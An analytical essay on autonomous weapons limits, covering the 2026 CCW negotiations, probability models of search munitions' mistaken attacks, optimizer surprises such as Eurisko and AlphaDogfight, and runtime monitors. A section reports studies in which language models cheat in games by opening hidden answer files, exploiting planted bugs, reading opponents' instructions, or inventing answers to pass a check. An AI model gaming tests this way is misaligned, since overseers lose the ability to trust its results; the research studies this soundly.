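Few governments publicly object to limits as such. They disagree mostly about whether the limits should be binding and who should decide the details. Russia welcomed the consensus report but told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It argued that the laws of war already apply in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Reuters (2026) reported in March that the United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient. According to a 2018 American white paper summarized by the Congressional Research Service, automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians.

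The argument from accuracy works against a complete ban but is much weaker against an operating envelope, since a munition that recognizes radars well still recognizes them when its commander confines it to a smaller area. The argument from existing law is more serious, because the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives and limit their effects applies to every weapon. But the ICRC points out that states disagree about which specific limits follow from that duty. No general rule sets a maximum search time, for instance. Austria warned that leaving such questions to each government would produce "a myriad of national approaches".

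Türkiye joined the consensus but told the group on 4 September that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It also held that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorized, including for navigation and self-protection. This claim is modest if self-protection only means steering away from a missile, but if it includes firing at whatever threatens the weapon, it could allow attacks on many targets outside the permitted classes.

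On the other side, Austria argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Switzerland, which wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, called the chair's draft of 3 September the minimum basis for moving forward. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. The campaign also counts 130 countries that support some kind of binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). These are an advocate's figures. The group works by consensus, so even a much larger majority could not have outvoted the opponents.

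### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. Edwards reported on the opening day that the United States was expected to oppose starting negotiations on a binding treaty.

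The talks ran through the night into Saturday, 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Løvold also blames the United States, though the last obstacle seems to have come from Russia.

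Any of the 128 parties can block a limit while the states draw up this instrument. A later CCW meeting would still have to agree to adopt the result as a binding protocol.

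## How far do a smaller area and a shorter time reduce mistaken attacks?

The American directive, the Geneva draft and the ICRC's proposal all mention area and time, but none sets a maximum for either. Choosing those limits depends partly on probability. Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out much of the mathematics between 2001 and 2007, for munitions like the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System that Sparrow described. They wanted to know how often such a munition would hit its target, but their formulas also show how often it would hit something else.

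### A munition among false targets

In the simplest model, a munition searches an area without covering any ground twice. The area contains one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. False targets, which are objects similar enough that the recognition software can mistake them for the real one, are scattered at random across the area. The software can also miss the real target. Because the munition can attack only once, a mistaken attack ends any chance of hitting the real target.

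The most important quantity is the false attack rate. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) defines it as the density of false targets, meaning objects the munition could mistake for real ones, multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks a false target it encounters. If 100 square kilometres contain ten false targets on average, and the munition has a 10% chance of attacking each one it encounters, the rate is 0.01 per square kilometre. The rate depends on the place as well as the software. Jacques expected it to be much lower when the munition is searching for a missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection.

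Let *a* be the false attack rate, *A* the area in square kilometres and *p* the chance that the software recognizes the real target when the munition reaches it. With false targets scattered at random, the chance of searching *x* square kilometres without a mistaken attack is e^(−ax). To hit the target, the munition must reach it without having made a mistake and then recognize it. Averaging over all the places where the target could be gives:

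P(target attacked) = p × (1 − e^(−aA)) / (aA)

The munition attacks nothing if it overlooks the target and also gets through the whole area without a mistake:

P(no attack) = (1 − p) × e^(−aA)

The remaining probability is the chance of a mistaken attack. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the same formulas in different notation. The formulas hold only if the target is in the area. If the target may be absent, Jacques multiplies the chance of success by the probability that it is present.

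### Narrowing the area with and without information

Suppose the radar-hunting munition recognizes the radar 80% of the time and has a false attack rate of 0.01. The commander could search all 100 square kilometres, pick 25 of them blindly, or search 25 in which intelligence has placed the radar. The formulas give these results, with rounded percentages:

| Area searched | Radar attacked | Mistaken attack | No attack | Mistaken attacks per attack on the radar |
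|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 km² | 51% | 42% | 7% | 0.83 |
| 25 km² chosen blindly | 18% | 20% | 62% | 1.13 |
| 25 km² known to contain the radar | 71% | 14% | 16% | 0.19 |

Blind narrowing halves each munition's risk of a mistaken attack, but it reduces the chance of hitting the radar even more. In three cases out of four, the radar is outside the smaller area, so any attack the munition makes there is a mistake. In the wider search, the munition often hits the radar and is used up before it can attack something else by mistake.

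A commander who still needs the radar destroyed will probably send more munitions. If four munitions search a quarter of the area each, the chance of hitting the radar rises to 71%, but the expected number of mistaken attacks rises to 0.80, almost twice the figure for one munition searching the whole area. Jacques considers dividing an area this way and remarks that the munitions in the parts without the radar find nothing. Although they find no real target, each has a 22% chance of attacking a false one by Jacques's formula. A tight area limit on each munition can therefore coincide with more mistaken attacks across the operation.

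Using information to narrow the search improves both results, because it removes false targets without removing the radar. The information can help even if it is sometimes wrong. If intelligence picks the right quarter of the area more than about 33% of the time, the munition makes fewer mistaken attacks per hit than it would searching the whole area. To match the 51% chance of hitting the radar, intelligence has to be right about 71% of the time. Between 33% and 71%, the commander accepts a lower chance of hitting the radar in return for fewer mistaken attacks per hit.

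Such information goes out of date quickly when the target can move. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001) describes a missile launcher that flees after firing. If it can drive in any direction, the area that might contain it grows with the square of the time since the launch. If intelligence places the radar within a circle of 25 square kilometres and its crew can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, the circle that might contain it grows to 100 square kilometres in less than six minutes. Having to keep to roads would slow this growth, but a commander who relies on an hour-old sighting may in effect be guessing where the radar is.

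Kish and colleagues also studied a target whose approximate position is known. The munition starts at the most likely point and searches outwards, where the target is less likely to be. In their example, the search extends to ten times the standard deviation of the target's position, and the planner allows at most a 20% chance of a mistaken attack. The search circle contains almost 400 false targets on average, so the software must reject nearly everything to stay within that limit. With a fixed sensor setting, the munition hits the target only 5.7% of the time. According to their formulas, stopping the search at two standard deviations raises the chance of hitting the target to about 55% under the same limit, even though the target lies outside the smaller circle about 14% of the time. Kish and colleagues found a similar benefit when they let the munition switch off its sensor partway out.

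In a cluttered place, even good information about the target's location may not prevent a high risk of mistaken attack. With a false attack rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in the main example, a munition searching the whole 100 square kilometres hits the radar 8% of the time and something else 92% of the time. Searching only a quarter of the area, chosen without knowing where the radar is, barely changes these figures, to 7% and 86%. Even if the commander knows which quarter contains the radar, the munition hits it only 29% of the time and makes a mistaken attack 69% of the time. Jacques found that for a search of 50 square kilometres, success starts to fall quickly once the rate rises above 0.01, so the main example is already close to that point.

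### The price of fewer mistaken attacks

The commander can also reduce mistaken attacks by raising the threshold, which determines how closely an object must match the target profile before the munition attacks. Like a narrower profile, a higher threshold also causes the munition to miss more targets.

Kish and colleagues looked for the best threshold for software to accept an object as a target, in an area that contains one real target and, on average, 25 false ones. The threshold that maximized the chance of attacking the real target, at 53.5%, gave a 31.8% chance of a mistaken attack. At this threshold the software recognized about 72% of real targets and accepted about 2.5% of false ones. When they capped the chance of a mistaken attack at 20%, the best achievable chance of attacking the real target fell only to 48.3%.

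The full curve in Rosario (2007), *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, shows the highest achievable probability of attacking the target for each permitted probability of a mistaken attack. In this example, raising the permitted probability of a mistaken attack above 31.8% does not increase the probability of attacking the target.

Lowering the chance of a mistaken attack from 31.8% to 20% avoids almost 12 mistaken attacks per 100 munitions and loses about five hits. Tightening the cap to 10% lowers the best chance of a hit to about 32% by the same formulas, so avoiding the next ten mistaken attacks loses about 16 hits. An armed force that objects to any cap because it reduces military value therefore has a weak case against a cap near 20% and a much stronger one against a cap near 10%.

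Rosario found that the whole curve drops as the expected number of false targets rises. If the area held five false targets instead of 25, the best setting would give about a 75% chance of hitting the target and a 15% chance of a mistake. A commander could achieve this reduction by confining the search to a fifth of the area, provided the target was in that fifth. If the number of false targets is uncertain, Rosario advises planners to overestimate it. The munition's setting will then be stricter than necessary and keep it within the cap, usually with only a small loss in hits. Overestimating doesn't help if the software is worse at telling objects apart than its makers believe.

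Carrying only one warhead also limits mistaken attacks. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) extended the model to vehicles with several or unlimited warheads. In the radar example, a vehicle with unlimited warheads that always searched all 100 square kilometres would attack the radar 80% of the time, compared with 51% for the single-use munition. It would also make one mistaken attack per mission on average, compared with 0.42.

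### What a time limit adds

If a munition covers new ground at a steady rate, a time limit is also an area limit. A munition that flies at 100 metres a second and scans a strip 500 metres wide searches three square kilometres a minute, so it could cover 60 of the 100 square kilometres in 20 minutes. If the commander has no idea where the radar is, a 20-minute limit is another form of blind narrowing. The munition then hits the radar 36% of the time and makes a mistaken attack 35% of the time. That is 0.98 mistaken attacks per hit, which is worse than the 0.83 for a complete search.

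A deadline can also make the best strategy less careful. Kish and colleagues let the threshold change during the flight and looked for the schedule with the most hits. Without a cap on mistaken attacks, the munition became steadily less selective, because a mistake sacrifices less of the search as the flight goes on and an unused munition is wasted anyway. By the end it accepted every object it met as a target, a tactic they call "go for broke". Varying the threshold this way raised the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4% over the best fixed threshold, which seems a small gain for a munition that attacks anything in its last moments. A low cap on mistaken attacks keeps the threshold almost constant, so a commander who sets a deadline should also set a cap or fix the threshold.

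Simple arithmetic also supports the stronger argument for short searches, which is that the commander's picture of the area goes out of date. Suppose a reconnaissance flight finds the area empty of civilian vehicles, and one such vehicle arrives every two hours on average. If arrivals are independent of one another, the chance that none has arrived after *t* hours is e^(−t/2). That is 88% after 15 minutes, 29% after the two and a half hours that Sari cites for the Harpy, and 14% after four hours. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), AI opens the way to longer and more open-ended deployments than older autonomous weapons allowed, which would push more missions towards the lower percentages.

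If a 15-minute search starts an hour after the reconnaissance flight, there is only a 54% chance that the area is still empty when the search ends, so shortening the delay would reduce mistaken attacks more than shortening the search.

The munition will attack an arriving vehicle only if it finds the vehicle and mistakes it for a radar. Traffic also tends to come in groups. When vehicles travel in convoys, the road stays empty for longer than if they travelled separately, but the munition may encounter dozens of vehicles at once when a column of refugees arrives.

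### What the model leaves out

Jacques compared the formulas with a simulation, and the results differed by less than 6%. According to Rosario, a colleague's more detailed simulation also agreed closely, and another colleague reproduced the results with a remote-controlled car whose camera searched for coloured shapes. These tests support the mathematics, but they can't establish the false attack rate for a real valley, on which the results depend heavily.

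Publicly available tests of recognition software often don't measure how frequently it mistakes civilian objects for military targets. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested detectors on military images but merged tanks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class, so its results show how well the software finds vehicles but not how often it would mistake a bus for a tank.

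Even a measured rate applies only to the kinds of object in the test. MSTAR, a collection of radar images used in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), contains ten classes of vehicle, and a newer collection covers 40 civilian models. A farming district could easily contain machinery that appears in neither. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists coping with new kinds of target and unfamiliar conditions among the requirements for such software. Rosario's advice to overestimate the number of false targets doesn't help much here, because a planner can't easily estimate how often the software would mistake unforeseen objects for targets.

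The rate also changes with the setting. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors on forest images with nobody in them. At one threshold, one of them, GLIP, reported about 21 people per image. Further training on such scenes greatly reduced GLIP's errors, but another detector went from no false reports to a few. War can also undo the benefit of such training. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that recognition gets worse as a long conflict makes the surroundings less like those in the training data, so a rate measured before the war may understate the actual rate a year later.

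An enemy will place false targets deliberately. Suppose it leaks a false position for the radar and sets up five decoys there, each with a 50% chance of fooling the munition. The decoys raise the chance of a mistaken attack from 22%, the figure for an ordinary quarter without the radar, to 98%. Narrowing the search, which helped when the intelligence was true, now sends the munition to the decoys. The model also counts attacks on decoys and attacks on hospitals as the same event, though an attack on a decoy only wastes a munition. A commander therefore needs separate rates of mistaken attack for decoys and for civilian objects.

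Trying to detect targets disguised as civilian ones can put real civilians at risk. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluated a warning system that looks for disguised uncrewed boats by checking whether a vessel moves like the type it appears to be. The system raised false alarms on 4.9% of harmless encounters overall, but on 12.3% of those with recreational boats, the class most relevant to a fast disguised craft. This system only alerts people, but if a weapon had the same error rates, a commander who knew only the average would badly underestimate the danger to people in recreational boats.

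Different munitions' errors can also be correlated. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of false target, which the software mistakes for real targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and 10% of the time overall. If one munition has already mistaken an unknown object for a target, the object is probably one of the harder kinds, and the chance that the next munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%. This calculation still assumes that the two munitions' errors are independent for any given kind of object. Two munitions with identical software that approach the same object from the same direction may be much more likely to make the same decision, so Jacques recommends different approach paths.

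These links weaken an otherwise useful safeguard, which lets a munition attack only after another has confirmed the target. In Jacques's simulations, which assumed independent errors, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49% at a false attack rate of 0.05. At a rate of 0.005, it lowered the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because both munitions had to recognize the real target. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) likewise found that confirmation reduced kills at false attack rates below about 0.005 but helped as the rate rose. In the example with three kinds of false target, the chance that both munitions mistake an object for a real target is 1.45%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

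The model also assumes that the munition can only attack each object or fly on. These percentages therefore don't apply to an optimizing munition, which can also change its plan.

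## Can an optimizing weapon still surprise its users inside the limits?

An optimizing munition sent to destroy a radar can choose its route, height, moment of attack and perhaps what to hit. Each extra choice multiplies the number of possible plans. An operating envelope reduces that number, often enormously, but the software still picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, and the commander may never have thought of that plan.

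### Counting the plans

If the munition makes 20 decisions in a mission and has ten options each time, it has 10^20 possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. If the envelope leaves only five decisions with three options each, 3^5 = 243 plans remain. An officer who spent a minute on each could review them all in about four hours.

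Most of that reduction comes from removing decisions. Twenty decisions with three options each still give about 3.5 billion plans, while five decisions with ten options each give only 100,000. A commander who wants a list of plans short enough to read should make some decisions in advance, such as the approach route, before trimming the options for the others.

Even 243 plans can produce far more than 243 outcomes, because the outcome of each plan depends on the surroundings. Striking from the north after ten minutes is reasonable if the road is empty but terrible if a bus has just stopped beside the radar. Suppose the munition may find any of four situations at each of its five decisions, such as an empty road, a passing lorry, a parked lorry or a crowd. That makes 1,024 possible sequences of situations and 248,832 combinations of plan and sequence. At a minute each, the officer would need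 almost six months without a break to check them all.

The problem gets worse when several munitions are used. Four munitions with 243 plans each have 243^4 joint plans, again about 3.5 billion. Many of these combinations are harmless, but in some the strikes interact. If one munition's strike blocks the road, traffic may queue beside the object that the next munition is about to attack, even though each munition has stayed within its own limits and nobody planned the queue.

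The number of possible plans can also exaggerate the difficulty. Millions of plans may differ only in details such as whether the munition turns a second earlier, and a commander can judge them as a group. The difficulty depends more on how many plans differ in ways the commander would care about, and which of those the software is likely to choose.

### Plans at the edge of a limit

Suppose the munition's chance of destroying the radar rises for 40 minutes after activation, because the crew eventually park and set up their equipment, and then falls. With no time limit, the munition attacks at 40 minutes, but with a 20-minute limit it attacks at 20 minutes. Whenever the score has a single peak like this, a limit changes the best plan only if it excludes the peak, and the best permitted plan is then at the limit itself.

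The same thing happened in the Air Force engineers' model of search munitions. When they capped the chance of a mistaken attack at 20%, the setting that hit the most targets reached that cap.

A commander should therefore set each limit on the assumption that the munition will attack right at that limit. Suppose the munition is forbidden to strike within 200 metres of a school, and the radar is easiest to hit where it slows down on the way into the village. The munition might then wait and strike at 201 metres. A margin that would be generous if strikes fell at random could therefore be too small. Knowing about this effect also makes the weapon's behaviour easier to predict, because the commander can examine the plans at the limits first.

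Very different plans may score highly, though. If a limit rules out the highest-scoring plan, the best remaining one can have little in common with it.

### Forbidden actions and allowed actions

Bans on particular actions run into a related problem, which the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how designers penalize the plan that a system rates best, and the system moves to the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the system probably chose the banned behaviour because it had a high score. Similar behaviours will often score well too, and may be just as dangerous.

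Suppose the munition estimates a 95% chance of destroying the radar by collapsing a bridge onto it, 94% by bringing down the embankment above the road, 91% by hitting a fuel tanker parked alongside, and 80% by diving straight at the radar. If the commander bans attacks on bridges, the munition chooses the embankment, and if the commander then bans attacks on embankments, it chooses the tanker. The two bans have lowered its estimated chance of success by four percentage points, and it still doesn't carry out the attack the commander had in mind.

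An allowed list is clearly better than a forbidden list for avoiding surprise, because it rules out everything it doesn't include. The rule "dive on the radar at the first opportunity, or abandon the attack" excludes the tanker whether or not the commander thought of tankers. If the commander leaves an action off an allowed list, the result is a missed opportunity rather than the unforeseen attack that an omission from a forbidden list may lead to.

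A list of permitted actions has to describe them at the right level. "Fly", "wait" and "dive on the radar" are harmless on their own, but a planner can combine them into waiting until an ammunition lorry arrives and then diving on the radar. A list of basic movements may exclude almost nothing, because surprising plans usually consist of ordinary steps.

### Eurisko's two fleets

An early case shows what can happen when people change the rules after an optimizer has exploited them. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko, a program that develops rules of thumb and uses them to guide its search. In 1981 he entered it in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design a war fleet on a budget of one trillion credits. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, and that a fleet could contain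 up to 100 different ships. A single ship therefore had roughly 10^50 possible designs before the rules excluded any.

The game's designers had modelled the game on a computer and concluded that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet. Most entrants brought fleets like that, and Lenat gave Eurisko a similar one to start from. After some 10,000 simulated battles (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*), Eurisko had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five. But after four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and Eurisko had 46.

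The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs before resuming the battle. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

Much of the fleet's design lay close to a limit. It had 96 ships out of a possible 100, and their agility was just above the minimum. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before. Lenat reports that the program derived its own rule of thumb favouring designs that were almost, but not quite, extreme.

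This is weaker evidence for the edge effect than it looks, because Eurisko already had a rule to study extreme cases. Lenat writes in *Nature of Heuristics II* that this rule led Eurisko to consider extreme ships early. Still, the simulated battles determined which of them survived.

The organizers then tried to close the loopholes. They prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. A draft of the new rules, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), proposed piecemeal fixes, including limiting each missile turret's ammunition, letting some dice rolls always hit a small fighter, and ending the practice of carrying single weapons just to absorb damage. Johnson reports that the organizers issued the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament.

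Eurisko won again, with a fleet that was largely the opposite of its first. Most of the ships were now very fast and had no armour, and a ship with great firepower and almost no defence played a key role. The new rules seem to have made slow, armoured fleets less valuable in general, so the best fleet was very different from the slightly altered version of the first that we would expect from the nearest-unblocked idea. A commander who adds a limit after a bad surprise can't assume that the next plan will resemble the last one.

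In *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009), Lenat recalls that damaged ships in the second fleet sank themselves, because the new rules rewarded the fleet's agility, which rose when it lost a damaged ship. That would be a textbook case of specification gaming, but the details may have changed in the retelling. In the same account, Lenat says the 1981 ships had no defence, which contradicts the heavy armour described in the 1983 paper.

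Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of running time, removed bad rules and claimed 60% of the credit for the win. Because of these reviews, he knew the fleet before the tournament, and only his opponents were surprised. If a munition plans after activation, its commander has no such chance to review the plan.

### Head-on gun attacks

Air combat is a case closer to weapons. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest in which eight teams' AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by people who helped run the contest, attributes Heron's success largely to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the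 agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against other agents, it scored 213 kills and lost 16 times.

American pilots may not normally make close-range, head-on gun attacks in training. One manual for trainee pilots, the U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, requires a 500-foot bubble around each aircraft, sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking a target with the gun, and prohibits head-on gun attacks. Related U.S. Navy guidance prohibits any gun attack within 45 degrees of the other aircraft's nose. These rules are mainly meant to prevent collisions. Such attacks are also dangerous in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

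Instructors had already banned Heron's tactic in training, so the Center for Public Integrity went too far in calling it "unimaginable for human pilots". Pilots also avoid it because it is hard. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival agent, describes facing the opponent and shooting as difficult to execute and untypical of fighter pilots. The tactic was a surprise because of an unwritten assumption that the agent would fight roughly as pilots train to fight. Anyone who had compared the contest's rules with the training rules could have seen that the contest allowed a tactic that training bans.

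A list of allowed controls would not have ruled out the tactic that Heron's agent used. The agents flew with throttle, stick and rudder, as a student pilot does, and Heron's agent built its tactic from those inputs.

The tactic would probably work less well in a real aircraft than the 5–0 score implies. DeMay and colleagues note that the agents had perfect information about the state of the fight, which real sensors don't provide, and that the human pilot flew with a virtual-reality headset.

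DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then flew AI agents in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, against human-piloted F-16s in 2023, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). This time the team imposed the missing norms. It trained and tested the agents for compliance with collision avoidance, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, according to a programme statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). Before the live flights, the programme also added a rule against overloading the airframe, which the simulations had lacked, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

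The agents flew 21 missions before the first dogfight, and the two pilots on board never had to take control from them. Some of the dogfights began head-to-head, and the aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to DARPA, the AI broke no training rules.

These flights are good evidence that developers can impose limits on method once someone has written them down, at least over a small number of carefully staged fights. They show much less about how far such limits weaken the agents in combat. The results of the dogfights are classified, so the public can't tell whether agents that obeyed the training rules still beat human pilots. DARPA also hasn't said whether the agents tended to fly right at the permitted distances, as the edge effect would suggest.

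### Experiments with stricter instructions

Newer experiments vary the restrictions deliberately, though they use language models playing games. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text-based games so that software could detect every use of them. In Wordle, for example, where the player has a few guesses to find a hidden word, they put the answer in a file that the model could find and open.

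Five models played three puzzles under three sets of instructions, ten times for each combination. One set gave only the rules of the game, another told the model to follow them, and the strictest explicitly forbade cheating. Every model cheated less as the instructions became stricter, but some cheating continued even under the ban.

In another test, Roth and colleagues made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and cheating rose for most models and puzzles. This should concern anyone who limits a weapon's attempts, because tightening one limit can increase the incentive to exploit a gap in another. If a short time limit cuts the munition's chance of succeeding with a direct dive from 80% to 50%, a plan involving the fuel tanker becomes a much better option by comparison. With only ten games per combination, the experiment is stronger evidence for the direction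 of this effect than for its size.

The models could act only through game moves and eight file commands, such as listing a folder or reading a file. This was in effect an allowed list, but it was broad enough that every planted cheat was possible. Removing the file commands would have made it impossible to open the answer file, whereas the written ban only made cheating rarer.

Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on a wider set of games. The models cheated in 17% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely by type of cheat. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited planted programming errors in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs but tried to alter them in only about 6%. A model that passes a test for one loophole may therefore still use another. Later models may well behave differently, but the same could be true of them.

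A system can game its score without taking any forbidden action. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the score itself is wrong from cases where the score is reasonable but the surroundings leave a way around the task, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Heron's head-on attacks fit the second description, and a rule against them was a suitable remedy. A wrong score needs a different remedy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives models a set of clerical tasks, one of which has an empty description, and tells them that a loose check will look for an answer in the right format. A model games the test if it invents an acceptable answer without mentioning that the description is missing. A list of permitted actions would not prevent this, because the model is supposed to submit an answer.

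A munition could have the same problem if its software counted the radar as destroyed whenever its signal stopped, because the crew might have switched the radar off. An operating envelope would keep the munition in the right area and stop it after 20 minutes, but it would not correct the objective.

### Which surprises remain

None of these systems had to find a radar among farms and bridges. Eurisko and the air-combat agents practised in simulators whose rules determined who won, and the X-62A's agents learned from what the programme manager described as billions of simulations. A munition over a real valley has to plan with incomplete information, so its plans should be less finely tuned. They may also exploit errors in that information. Lenat thought most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game and had little application to real naval design. A weapon that relied on a similar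 error would attempt a plan that could not work, which might surprise its commander as much as a successful plan would.

Language models' tendency to ignore bans applies less directly to optimizing weapons. A planner that deletes every forbidden plan before comparing scores can't choose one, provided the device that enforces the limit works. The nearest-unblocked problem still applies, because it arises even when the software follows every ban.

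Limits on area, time and number of attacks work well against surprises about where and when a weapon attacks and how many attacks it makes. However cleverly the weapon plans, an attack within those limits happens in a place and period that the commander could study beforehand. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes understanding the process by which a system works from knowing the outcome. It accepts that limits can make the consequences more predictable, though the process inside AI software may stay unpredictable. For questions about the place, time and number of attacks, the commander can largely do without understanding that process.

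The choice of target is harder to predict. Suppose an area contains six enemy radars and the commander sends four munitions. They can destroy four of the six in 360 different orders, all within the target-class limit. The order may matter a great deal if the first strike prompts the other crews to drive into a town. The commander can remove this surprise by specifying the order, or by giving each munition an area with only one radar, if the intelligence is good enough.

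Surprises in how the weapon attacks are the hardest to prevent. A list of forbidden methods excludes only those that somebody thought of, though existing rules for human soldiers and pilots are a sensible place to look for more. The only reliable way to exclude the rest is to list the complete attacks the weapon may carry out, including their timing. But a munition that may only "dive on the radar at the first opportunity" has almost no planning left to do, so it behaves much like one with a fixed trigger rule.

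## Do the limits hold in the field?

A complete list of permitted attacks protects people only if the weapon keeps to it. Engineers can enforce limits on place, time and number of attacks with fairly simple devices, and they can use a separate monitor to control software that is too complicated to check. In the best-documented accidents, the main problem was usually that people had drawn a limit too broadly or had fired before meeting its conditions, rather than a fault in the devices.

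### Clocks, boundaries and self-destruction

In the radar-hunting munition, a clock can disable the warhead 20 minutes after activation, and a position check can stop it from arming outside the permitted area. A drone that carries several missiles would also need an attack counter. These devices are most dependable when they act directly on the firing circuit. If they only send messages to the planning software, one fault in that software can defeat them all.

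A position check needs a boundary that someone drew beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target using a human-drawn map. Such a map may be wrong or out of date, but a person can inspect it before launch.

A munition still carries its explosive when its time limit expires. Self-destruction sets off the explosive wherever the munition is, so a munition near a village should first fly to an empty field that planners have picked. Self-deactivation causes no blast but leaves the explosive on the ground, where a farmer could find it. Either can fail, so the mine protocol requires one to back up the other.

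### Limits on average and limits on every action

Software that practises in a simulator can learn to respect limits, but what it learns may be weaker than it sounds. One common method assigns a cost to each violation and trains the software to solve this problem:

maximize E[score] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Here E means the average over many missions, and *d* is the highest average cost the developers will accept. If a strike outside the area has a cost of 1 and *d* is 0.01, the software meets the constraint even if one mission in 100 ends with such a strike. An army that launched 1,000 of these munitions could then expect up to ten strikes outside the area.

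Those strikes would probably be concentrated in the missions where they help most, such as those in which the radar has parked just across the boundary, because that gives an optimizing munition the best score. If the limit is on the average distance outside the area, an average of five metres allows 199 missions with no violation and one strike a kilometre outside. The average also describes only the practice missions, and it may be higher over a real valley.

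A veto applies to every action instead:

a<sub>t</sub> ∈ A(s<sub>t</sub>) at every step *t*

The munition may take action *a* in situation *s* only if *a* belongs to *A*, the set of actions allowed in that situation. The veto blocks a forbidden strike however high it scores.

Average constraints are still useful for risks that nobody can eliminate. Almost any strike near a road carries some risk to passers-by, so a veto on all risk would prevent almost every attack. Average constraints and vetoes also work well together. If the trained software proposes a strike outside the area in 1% of missions, and the veto misses 1% of those proposals, one mission in 10,000 ends with such a strike, provided the two failures are independent.

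### A simple monitor over complicated software

Engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system. When a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit, it switches control to a backup controller that provides a safe response. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a simple backup controller and its switch can serve as a small trusted base that engineers can verify thoroughly, while leaving the neural network unverified.

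The monitor has to step in before a violation. *Certified Control* distinguishes the safe region from a smaller recovery region, from which the backup controller can always keep the system safe. Suppose a munition must stay inside a square of 10 by 10 kilometres, flies at 100 metres a second and needs a radius of 500 metres to turn. If it flies straight at the boundary, it must start turning at least 500 metres away. Its position may be wrong by up to 50 metres, and it flies 10 metres between checks if the monitor checks ten times a second, so the margin has to be 560 metres. The munition can therefore fly freely in only the inner 79 of the 100 square kilometres. A munition that flies faster or turns more widely would need a larger margin, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers have to write a switching rule for each use.

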